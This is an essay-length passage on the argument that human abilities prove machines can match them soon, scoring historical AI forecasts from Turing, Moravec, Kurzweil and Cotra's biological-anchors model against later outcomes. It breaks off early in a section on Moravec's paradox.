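# The argument from human ability to machine ability, and its record as a forecasting tool

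## What the argument claims and what it leaves out

The existence-proof argument is the inference that, because humans can do a task, a machine can do it too, and will do it soon. People have made it about seeing, talking, handling objects and driving, and now make it about thinking in general. Humans already recognise faces and steer through traffic, which shows that a system with these abilities is possible. But the fact that people can drive is, on the face of it, no evidence about the year in which a car will drive itself. Forecasters have still used human ability to predict dates, and anyone can check those dates against what happened.

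Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded the start-up Safe Superintelligence, gave a very short version of the argument in a June 2025 speech at the University of Toronto. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he said, "The brain is a biological computer," and concluded that a digital computer should be able to do the same things. He said an AI could learn anything a person can learn. He called the timing uncertain and put it at three, five, maybe ten years.

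With the steps written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Human beings do the task.
2. Human beings are physical systems.
3. So some physical system can do the task.
4. So a machine that people build can do the task.
5. So people will build such a machine soon.

### Why the steps up to possibility hold

Nobody disputes that people do the task, and nearly everyone in the debate grants that people are physical systems. The step that needs an argument is from "some physical system can do it" to "a machine that people build can do it", since bodies grow and no engineer has ever assembled one. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues for this step using brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense of a system of law-governed parts, that people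 will have the capacity to emulate it, and that an emulated brain would be an AI. He concludes that there will be AI unless something stops people from using that capacity.

The physicist David Deutsch states the middle step of this argument more strongly in a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website. He appeals to the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate, in any level of detail, anything that the laws of physics require objects to do. If that is right, artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) must be possible.

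Philosophers have objected to the step from human ability to machine ability. J.R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose argued that the brain relies on quantum processes no algorithm captures, and Hubert Dreyfus that it does not work by following symbolic rules. Chalmers replies that the brain Penrose describes is still a mechanism, that the one Dreyfus describes may be too, and that engineers could in principle build something that uses the same processes. John Searle and Ned Block objected that a perfect imitation of human behaviour might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. That measure is enough for driving or folding laundry, since a passenger wants the car to get through the junction whether or not it understands junctions.

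The reply to Penrose keeps machine ability possible by counting any artefact as a machine, including kinds that nobody knows how to design, but the people who give dates are nearly always thinking of digital computers. In an April 2025 post against a forecast of AGI by 2027, the blogger christyjestin grants that the brain is a proof of concept but doubts that AGI is possible on computer hardware at all, because brains and computers have such different strengths and failures. Universality resolves this doubt in principle, but only given "enough time and memory", which is a generous assumption. The doubt has mostly been settled for narrower skills, since machines already label photographs and hold conversations, and some drive without a human driver.

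### What "soon" needs

Chalmers's conclusion includes the words "before long", which he defines as "within centuries". This makes the last step a modest claim, much weaker than a forecast of years or decades. In 2010, Chalmers himself thought human-level AI was somewhat more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that natural intelligence should give "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. That comparison weakens his claim about timing, because birds flew throughout human history before 1903. Anyone in any century could have drawn the same inference, and "in short order" would have been wrong nearly every time.

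Moravec's version argues that since blind evolution produced intelligence, clever engineers should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine this argument premise by premise and find two weak steps. One is the inference that because evolution produced intelligence, it was not hard for evolution to do so. Every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, even if only one planet in an astronomically large number ever gets that far. The existence of people is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom think other evidence, such as separate lineages evolving similar abilities, can make up for much of this weakness, though how much depends on unsettled questions about how observers should reason from their own existence.

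The argument's other weak step matters more for predicting dates. Even if the problem was manageable for evolution, the argument also needs the assumption that engineers will solve it in a reasonable time. Shulman and Bostrom insist that this optimism be stated as a separate premise and supported independently of the evolutionary argument. They also point out that someone optimistic enough about engineers would not need the evolutionary argument at all, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely difficult for evolution.

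Computing power is the obvious candidate for the outside support, and forecasters have often tried to work out how much is needed by estimating how fast the brain computes. The amount depends heavily on how the machine is developed. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that replaying the evolution of nervous systems in a year of computer time would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), when the fastest supercomputer of the day reached about 10^16. A smarter search might cut that by 5 orders of magnitude or by 25, and they found no basis for saying which. Location matters too, because a driverless car needs the computing power on board, not in a data centre. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, designed its own chip for a computer that has to fit in the trunk of a car and run off the car's battery, as Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi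 fleet* (2026) describes.

Then somebody has to find the right program. In 2010, Chalmers thought this was the biggest bottleneck. Deutsch went further in 2012 and judged that the field had made no progress towards AGI in six decades because it lacked a philosophical idea. That verdict has aged badly, but Deutsch's position still shows that someone can be certain AGI is possible and refuse to say it is near. If the program learns from examples, those examples have to exist too. christyjestin argues that in robotics, where the range of possible movements is continuous and enormous, developers draw on human knowledge and demonstrations wherever they can, and that the supply of such guidance is what limits progress.

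Sensors and bodies are easy to overlook because the person used as proof already has eyes, skin and hands. A program equal to the brain would still need a camera and a gripper good enough to replace them. The proof also holds only at the human rate of error. Customers or regulators may demand fewer mistakes than people make, which would push the date back, or accept more, which would bring it forward. Someone also has to fund the work until it succeeds. Sutskever has remarked that companies love scaling up a known recipe, since more data and computing reliably produce a better model, while money spent on open-ended research may produce nothing. If progress depends on a new idea, a large budget is weaker evidence of an early date than it seems.

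Chalmers qualifies the argument with the phrase "absent defeaters", which works like "unless something prevents it". When he presented the argument in a 2009 talk, a writer on the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that this reduced it to "X is true" unless something shows otherwise. Chalmers's paper avoids making the argument trivial by limiting defeaters to whatever keeps intelligent systems from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. Chalmers concedes that shortages of resources are a grey area, since a society without the money or the chips might count as prevented from using its capacity or as never having had it. A forecaster who wants credit for predicting a date has to account for these shortages.

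### Other conclusions from the same fact

Some people use human ability only to define a goal and show that it is reachable. In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls the brain the only known existence proof of general intelligence. He therefore defines AGI as a system with all the brain's cognitive capabilities. Neither the proof nor the definition implies a date, and the conversation treats it as an open empirical question whether larger versions of present models will be enough. Hassabis does estimate that AGI is four years away, or perhaps less, but according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), his estimate reflects growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical path. That is a separate premise, which could be false even though the brain shows that general intelligence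 is possible.

Others combine the existence proof with a forecast. *Why AGI is closer than you think*, an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, offers the brain as an existence proof that general intelligence can emerge from blind evolution. It adds forecasts of more efficient algorithms and hardware, and concludes that systems able to emulate people on most tasks are "probable within 15 years". The essay states at least some of the extra premises needed for a date, and the 15-year figure comes from those premises.

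Engineers can also use human ability to argue for a particular design, but this inference is weaker than it looks. For example, people drive with two eyes and no laser, so one might conclude that a car should need only cameras. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects that conclusion. Human drivers show that eyes are sufficient when combined with a human brain. If a car's program is less capable than a brain, a richer sensor may make up part of the difference. Shulman and Bostrom make a parallel point about evolution, whose success shows that one route to intelligence works but doesn't show that it is the only route or the easiest.

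The argument can also be used to infer a fault in present machines from human ability. In November 2025, five months after the Toronto speech, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning that they apply much less of what they have learned to new situations. Patel then asked why models need so much more data than people do. A teenager can drive after about ten hours of practice. Sutskever takes the fact that people learn this way as proof that it can be done, and so as a sign that current methods lack some principle of learning.

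This inference needs premises of its own. The teenager starts those ten hours with eyes and a visual system that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so the comparison may credit learning with what was inherited. Sutskever raised this possibility in reply to Patel, and thinks the case for it is strong in vision and movement. His counter-evidence is that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and robustly, although both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. One possible obstacle he names is that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case part of the human advantage is processing power. The reverse argument doesn't yield a date. If anything, it should push forecasts later, since it adds an undiscovered principle to the requirements.

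### Hardware, software and the part that came last

When a machine gains a human ability, it is useful to know whether missing hardware or missing software had held it back. Hardware here means processors, sensors, motors and bodies. Software means the programs and trained models that turn sensor readings into action, including what those models learned from data.

The line between software and computing power was clear enough when programmers wrote every rule by hand, but training blurs it. The board game Go has about 10^170 possible positions, far too many for any computer to search. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion in 2016, had learned beforehand which moves were plausible, so during a game it followed up only those. Hassabis calls this "precompute", by which he means that training a neural network uses a huge amount of computing in advance and compresses the result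 into an efficient artefact. That artefact would ordinarily be called software, yet most of its quality comes from the processor time used to train it.

The need for data makes it even harder to separate advances in algorithms from advances in equipment. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over thirty or forty years with electron microscopes and other costly equipment. Hassabis thinks that was just about enough. One could attribute AlphaFold's timing either to a better algorithm or to the microscopes that helped produce its training data.

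An idea can take little computing to test but a great deal more before anyone knows its worth. Patel and Sutskever discussed this same difficulty in the history of the field. Sutskever said that some researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but couldn't convince anyone because their computers were too small, so computing was the bottleneck. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, seems to have needed little computing, since no experiment in the original 2017 paper used more than 64 graphics chips. Patel objected that the design became standard only as people confirmed it with more and more computing, and Sutskever agreed.

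The practical approach is to count the trained program as software, record separately the resources used to train it, and look for cases where someone changed one part and kept the rest. For example, if a robot fails at a task under its own program but succeeds when a person steers it by remote control, its body is good enough for that task.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast fairly requires four pieces of information: whether the forecaster gave human ability as a reason, the date and any condition attached to it, what machines achieved and when, and which part came last. "Solved" is too vague a description of what machines achieved, because it can refer to a demonstration, test parity or deployment. A demonstration means the system worked once. Test parity means it matched people on a stated test, which may be much narrower than the task in ordinary life. Deployment means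 it works as a routine service. These can be years apart. In the same interview, Sutskever puzzled over models that scored very well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug in a program, introduced a second bug and then brought back the first.

Two forecasts that Chalmers lists show why the reason for a forecast matters as much as the date. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that machines would set off a runaway growth of intelligence by 2021. He got the date, which he later disowned, by extrapolating hardware trends, so its failure is mainly evidence against that method. Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive by 2030, based on an estimate of when people could emulate an entire brain. Kurzweil did reason from the human example, but if human-level AI arrives by 2030 without brain emulation, he will have been right about the date and wrong about the reason, and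 any score of his forecast should record both.

Many forecasters gave no reason for their predictions, or none that later writers passed on. Deutsch, for example, reports that in 1968 Arthur C. Clarke expected thinking machines by 2001, but doesn't report why. Clarke's error is evidence about how well people predict AI, but a forecast's success or failure bears on the existence-proof argument only if the forecaster relied on that argument.

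## Forecasts built on the brain's computing power

One version of the existence-proof argument does produce a date. A forecaster estimates how much computing the human brain does, plots how much computing a given sum of money buys each year, and finds the year when that sum will buy as much as the brain does. The brain is then used both to show that human-level ability is possible and to estimate how much computing it requires. These forecasts are easier to score than most because the brain estimate, the hardware trend and the date for human-level ability are separate claims, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another.

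### Turing's estimate of storage

Turing (1950) made an early forecast of this kind in the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end and said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10^9 digits, at least against a blind man, which is half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He saw little problem with speed, because the parts of a 1950 computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He forecast that in about fifty years a computer with 10^9 digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying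 it correctly after five minutes of questioning.

Turing called the remaining problem "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years would produce roughly 10^9 digits, if none of their work was discarded. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a much simpler program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and change it. Turing expected the machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, and this is roughly true of engineers and their neural networks today.

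Supercomputers had a billion bytes of memory by 1990, earlier than Turing forecast and about eight times what he thought the game needed. But no program was near his standard in 2000, and the language models that meet it date from the 2020s. Turing correctly identified programming as the main obstacle but still set the date too early. His only estimate of its size, sixty people working for fifty years, covers the labour of writing the program but not the time it takes to discover what to write.

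### Moravec's calculation from the retina

The best-known calculation comes from Hans Moravec, the roboticist who thought in 1976 that natural intelligence was a reason for great confidence about machines. In the 1970s he was trying to make a robot see, using a computer that executed about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalls that the computer took hours to match the views from two cameras, while human vision does vastly more every tenth of a second. His adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how he concluded that existing computers were too slow and tried to work out how much faster they had to be.

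His way in was the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Part of it detects edges and movement before any signal reaches the brain, and people who worked on robot vision had written programs that did the same two jobs. Comparing them gave him a rate of exchange between nerve tissue and computer instructions. In the version he published in 1999, the sum runs as follows:

1. The retina reports on about one million small regions of the image, about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
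2. An efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The retina's processing tissue weighs about 0.02 grams and the brain about 1,500 grams, a ratio of 75,000.
4. Multiplying 10^9 by 75,000 gives 7.5 × 10^13, which Moravec rounded up to 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Scaling by weight assumes that a gram of brain does as much useful computing as a gram of retina, which nobody had shown. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13. He later switched to size because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives about 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. Scaling by those counts alone would multiply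 the retina's figure by only 1,000 and put the brain at 10^12, a hundredth of the figure he settled on.

In the late 1990s, computer performance seemed to be doubling every year. At that pace, a hundredfold error in an estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the forecast date for equivalent hardware by less than seven years, so even a poor estimate gives a usable date.

A bigger problem is that Moravec's figure assumes very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. His 10^14 instructions per second allow only 1,000 per second for each neuron. Moravec concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. Programmers had written roughly this kind of program for the retina, but they had no idea what the equivalent would be for most of the brain.

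Moravec's one check on the total was a comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, one thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and counted the close match as support for the estimate. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency. The figure of one thirtieth came from dividing Deep Blue's computing power by the brain estimate, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times more computing power to win, one third would have sounded plausible as well.

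### The dates, and what the machines could do

Moravec's forecast dates depended on how much he thought people would pay for a computer. In the 1970s, using a brain estimate of 10^12, he argued that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match the brain in about ten years by connecting a million microprocessors, at a cost of a few billion dollars. In *Mind Children*, he expected $10 million supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to do so by 2030. (He later remembered the $1,000 figure as $10,000.) In his 1998 paper, he raised the requirement to 10^14 but still expected home computers to meet it before 2030, because prices had begun to fall faster. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), the inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching a brain takes far more computing, 2 × 10^16 operations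 per second, and that a $1,000 computer would provide it in 2023.

Moravec's later forecasts were very good as forecasts of hardware. By 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, into a machine that Moravec says ran at over 10^13 operations per second in a benchmark test. That was about six years before his deadline and cost less than he had predicted. Yudkowsky dates the crossing of that threshold to 2008, which would still have met the deadline. Cheap hardware also arrived early. In 2017 Nvidia sold a $700 graphics card that could do about 11 trillion arithmetic operations per second, and in 2025 a $2,000 card passed 10^14. A graphics card needs a computer around it, and simple arithmetic isn't quite what Moravec meant by instructions, but neither difference would shift the date by more than a few years. Kurzweil's date was wrong, since $1,000 in 2023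 bought less than a hundredth of the computing power he had forecast, measured in the same kind of arithmetic.

Machines with human abilities did not appear along with the 10^13 supercomputers. No one would have known what program to run on the Virginia Tech machine to produce a mind. In 2004 Moravec's own company, Seegrid, was building vehicles that navigated by sight using about a billion operations per second, which he rated as the brainpower of a guppy. Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov only began publishing their method for training neural networks with several layers in 2006, and Yudkowsky credits that work with setting off the deep-learning revolution.

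Moravec could answer that nobody in AI borrowed the computer. In his 1998 paper he had predicted that the first machines with a brain's power would go to physicists, since it made no sense to tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to produce one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He also attributed the field's slow progress to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, because research groups multiplied and moved to smaller, cheaper machines. After 1990 the power available to individual programs doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech, read print and steer vehicles along highways. This history is good evidence for the paper's main claim that AI performance tends to improve as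 fast as researchers' hardware does.

The household robot is a cleaner test because its requirements were modest and computers that met them were on sale. In 1999 Moravec expected that by 2010 human-sized robots with lizard-like abilities would be able to dust, vacuum and take out the garbage, using 5,000 MIPS. High-end personal computers had far more than 5,000 MIPS by 2010, but no such robot was on sale. The 1998 preface had already named household robots as the one big exception to the good record of *Mind Children*'s near-term projections, and Moravec added, "But, this time for sure!" In both cases the robot failed to appear even though the computing power was available, so a shortage of processing power cannot be the whole explanation.

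Critics have sometimes judged Moravec too harshly by using the wrong date for his main forecast. *Mind Children* mentions human equivalence in forty years, which means 2028. Yudkowsky treats 2010 as the forecast for human-level AI, but the sentence in the book that mentions 2010 is about the price of hardware. By the late 1990s Moravec was also allowing time to develop the software. He described four generations of robots, with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human, and expected the last around 2040, at least ten years after he expected home computers to have the necessary hardware.

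Moravec also knew that the programs would need to learn. Replying to commentaries on the 1998 paper, on a page from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he wrote that most human intuition is unconscious and requires terabytes of accumulated knowledge and enormous speed. The paper describes how robots would get that knowledge. Large computers at the factory, perhaps with a thousand times the power of the robot's own, would process big sets of training examples and distil the results into programs to copy into every robot. This is close to how companies now build AI systems. Yet Moravec calculated his dates from the cost of running a finished mind and did not include the cost of the factory computers.

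### Adding the cost of training

Two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, redid the calculation in 2020. Carlsmith (2020) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulting more than thirty experts and comparing four methods. One generalises Moravec's, scaling up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Another counts the signals that pass between neurons and estimates the arithmetic needed for each. Most of the estimates from this method fall between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. The other two use physical limits on energy use and the amount of communication between the brain's parts. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain at its tasks, and put the chance that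 it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent. These figures assume the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

Moravec's 10^14 and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 both fall inside the 10^13 to 10^17 range, so twenty years of further neuroscience had not narrowed it much. Carlsmith gave no date for AI. His estimate became an input to a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors", which set out to say when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, a long review on Scott Alexander's blog, goes through the method:

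1. Estimate how much computing the brain does when it runs.
2. Estimate how much computing it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that does as much.
3. Reduce that requirement each year for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result with less computing.
4. Estimate how much computing a developer could afford each year, from the price of chips and the willingness to spend.
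5. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

In Cotra's model, AI arrives in the first year *t* in which *S*(*t*) × *P*(*t*) ≥ *R* / *A*(*t*). Here *S* is the money a developer will spend on one training run, *P* is the computing each dollar buys, *R* is the computing that training would have required in 2020, and *A* is the improvement in algorithms since 2020. Moravec's calculation had only a price trend and a target, whereas Cotra's also accounts for better algorithms and includes the computing needed for learning in its target.

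Nobody knew *R*, so Cotra used anchors, each a guess at the training requirement based on a biological quantity. A low one uses a human lifetime. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for thirty years, about a billion seconds, performs 10^24 FLOP in total. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10^23. At the other extreme, Cotra counted all the computing in the nervous systems of all the animals in evolutionary history, which comes to more than 10^40. The guesses in between are for a network of roughly the brain's size, trained by existing methods. They differ in whether the system has to plan seconds, weeks or years ahead, because training takes more computing when each attempt lasts longer. Cotra weighted and combined the guesses to get a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

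The lifetime anchor has since had a partial test: developers have trained language models on well over 10^24 FLOP, and none has the full range of human abilities. A learning method as good as the brain's might have needed no more than that, so the outcome fits Sutskever's complaint that models learn less from their experience than people do. It also shows that the existence proof alone is not enough to estimate how much computing a machine's training will take. The amount that is enough for a brain may not be enough for a machine, because the brain starts with whatever evolution built into it and learns by a procedure that nobody has reproduced.

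### When the method is unknown

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had made and disowned his own hardware-based forecast, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. He wrote his 2021 essay as an imagined argument with Moravec in 1988 and Open Philanthropy in 2020, and he invented most of their replies. He argues that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can graph the first but not the second, and they have almost no information about the third. Not knowing either the second or the third is enough to make the date unreliable.

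Yudkowsky compares these forecasts to one based on the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either would use it to think.

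He argues that a sufficiently skilled designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations than the brain, so the brain's figure is not even a minimum. A neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second, so any quick act of perception has to finish in about a hundred sequential steps, and the brain compensates by using billions of neurons at once. A chip performs billions of steps one after another, and a fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. An unskilled designer might need vastly more operations than the brain, and the brain's computing power doesn't show where engineers fall between these extremes in any given year.

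Cotra's model assumed that improving methods would halve the computing required every two or three years. Yudkowsky replied that, applied to the past, this assumption implies that someone using only the techniques of 2006, with 8 to 16 times the computing that AlphaGo used, could have built a program that played Go at a professional level. He found this incredible, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. Some discoveries make possible a task that no affordable amount of computing would have achieved before, and a model that assumes a smooth rate of improvement leaves them out. He also predicted that forecasts based on the methods of their own day will tend to give dates that are too late, because people rarely lose knowledge of how to build things and researchers look for cheaper ways to build them.

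Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, had defended a version of the brain comparison earlier in 2021 against people who thought AI must be distant because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. He argued that evolution produces complicated and efficient designs even where a simple and wasteful one would work. If AI required only a plain neural network ten times the size of a brain, human brains would still look exactly as they do now. He concluded that the brain's mysteries are almost no evidence that AI is hard. In his view, a sceptic has to name a property of the brain and argue both that AI needs it and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power.

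Kokotajlo's precedent was flight. In 1900 a sceptic could have listed many things about birds that no engineer understood, such as how they soar for long distances without flapping or keep their balance in gusts. Kokotajlo guessed that the key variable was an engine's power-to-weight ratio. He had an assistant collect data on engines, which showed the ratio improving over many decades and reaching that of bird muscle at around the time the Wright brothers flew. He concluded that progress in engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, while insight and experiment determined who invented it. More power also makes design easier, since even an inefficient aircraft will fly if its engine is strong enough. He expected bigger networks and longer training to make AI easier to design in the same way.

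Kokotajlo's argument is much better than Moravec's 1976 use of birds, which would have justified the same optimism in any century, because it gets its date from the development of engines. But it is hard to know in advance which variable will matter as engines did for flight. Kokotajlo formed his guess before he saw the data, but a century after the event, when everyone knew that aircraft had needed light engines. A commenter offered nuclear fusion as an opposing precedent, since stars prove that fusion works but power stations still do not run on it. Kokotajlo called flight weak evidence because it is a single case, and wanted a survey of other inventions that have a model in nature. He had also sketched a very simple aircraft to show how easy design becomes with a powerful engine, but then had to add a note that its low centre of gravity would not keep it stable.

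The two positions disagree about whether computing power is like the brain's 20 watts, so that matching the brain's level tells us nothing, or like engine power, so that matching it at least suggests the right decade. Since 2020 the evidence has mostly favoured the comparison with engines. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, notes that AI has improved largely because companies built giant data centres, and that the improvement has followed regular trends as training grew. Supplying a computer with more watts while leaving the computing the same has never had a comparable effect. This evidence supports measuring computing power, but it doesn't show that the brain's level is the one AI needs to reach. Kokotajlo's engines had to match bird muscle because the physics of lift is the same for both, and nobody has shown that brains and neural networks share anything so exact.

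### Where the Cotra model went wrong

Alexander's 2026 article assesses the model term by term. It relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Tom Davidson's later version of the model with measurements from the research group Epoch AI. Crox found that Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about how fast spending would grow and how fast computing would get cheaper. Alexander calls this an impressive achievement, since in 2020 it meant predicting the data-centre boom. Cotra and Davidson left out the length of training runs, which also grew.

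Cotra and Davidson's largest error was about algorithms. They expected algorithmic progress of about 30 per cent a year, so that the same computing would do 1.3 times as much, but the measured rate was about 200 per cent, a factor of 3. Crox multiplied all the factors together and found that they had expected effective computing to grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas it grew 10.7-fold. Physical computing alone grew about 3.6-fold, as much as they had expected from chips, money and algorithms combined. On these figures, underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall in their forecast, measured in orders of magnitude.

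An error of that size matters because it compounds. Alexander puts the gap the model has to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's model has many more parts, so these are not its dates, but faster growth shortens its forecast in the same way. Davidson's version of the model gave 2043, and the date moved to 2030 when Crox put in Epoch's numbers. The strange anchors attracted most of the criticism at the time but hardly affected the result. The highest and lowest cancel out, and using only a brain-sized network that plans hours to days ahead gives almost the same result.

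Cotra acknowledged that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on that part of her forecast than on any other. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who had rebuilt six leading image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019. They trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the network that had set the standard in 2012, and recorded how much computing that took. The 2019 network needed about 44 times less computing than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months. The paper also reported that the computing needed by software that solves optimisation problems had halved about every 13 months over 21 years.

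Cotra then chose a slower rate than either, for sensible reasons. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on those benchmarks, but nobody can work directly on reducing the computation needed for a system that does not exist yet, and such a system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Even without this adjustment, the estimate would have been too low, since halving every 16 months is an efficiency gain of only about 70 per cent a year. Later research found that the measured speed of progress differs by a factor of ten between easy tasks and hard ones. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the possible reductions in computation, while the most advanced systems had much more room for improvement.

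Several readers had seen the risk. The blogger nostalgebraist complained in passing that the algorithm forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in 2022 that algorithms would probably improve faster than the model assumed, and that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for the most important rates. Using a range of values for algorithmic progress would have raised the probability of early dates. As published, the model gave AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the middle date of today's forecasts.

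One reader of the 2026 article suggested that social pressure had largely settled the answer beforehand. The reader argued that if Cotra had used a higher rate of progress, she would have adjusted something else and still arrived at a respectable date. Yudkowsky had hinted at this in 2021 when he observed that AI forecasts always seem to land thirty years ahead, as Cotra's did. Alexander replied that Cotra had only one suitable study to work from, which left her little freedom to choose the result. The reader pointed out that when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she changed about five things, and none of them was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. This shows that the forecast could have been adjusted to reach a preferred date, but doesn't show that anyone did so.

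Cotra's median year is still 25 years away, so nobody can yet score the forecast. Alexander's judgment that it was about twenty years too late rests on a comparison with newer forecasts, most of which fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The measured inputs are more certain, but the threefold annual gain applies to the most advanced general AI systems, which have thousands of researchers and enormous budgets behind them. If rates of progress can differ tenfold between tasks, that figure is a poor guide to how quickly software for a robot's hands is improving. A forecaster who used it to predict progress in folding laundry would repeat Cotra's mistake with AlexNet in the other direction.

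Wrong assumptions about software explain both the early and the late errors. Anyone who took 2010, Moravec's date for a supercomputer with the brain's computing power, as the date for human-level AI assumed that the software would arrive with the hardware, and was at least sixteen years too early. Cotra modeled software separately but assumed it would improve too slowly, so her forecast was late compared with current ones. Moravec's other date, about 2030 for a $1,000 machine with the same power, may still prove close to when human-level AI arrives, though perhaps for a reason he left out of his calculation. Once such a machine costs $1,000, a laboratory with $100 million can buy a hundred thousand of them. That is enough to train very large systems and try out many methods, which a single brain-sized supercomputer in 2004 could not have done.

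## Why skills people find easy can be hard to program

Forecasters who treat software separately from hardware still have to predict which software will come first. In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. It is close to the opposite of what people often assume, without noticing, when they apply the existence-proof argument to everyday skills. They assume that machines will learn the tasks people find easy before the hard ones, so if any toddler can tell a cat from a dog, that skill can't be hard to program.

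Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, compares two tasks in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024). People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

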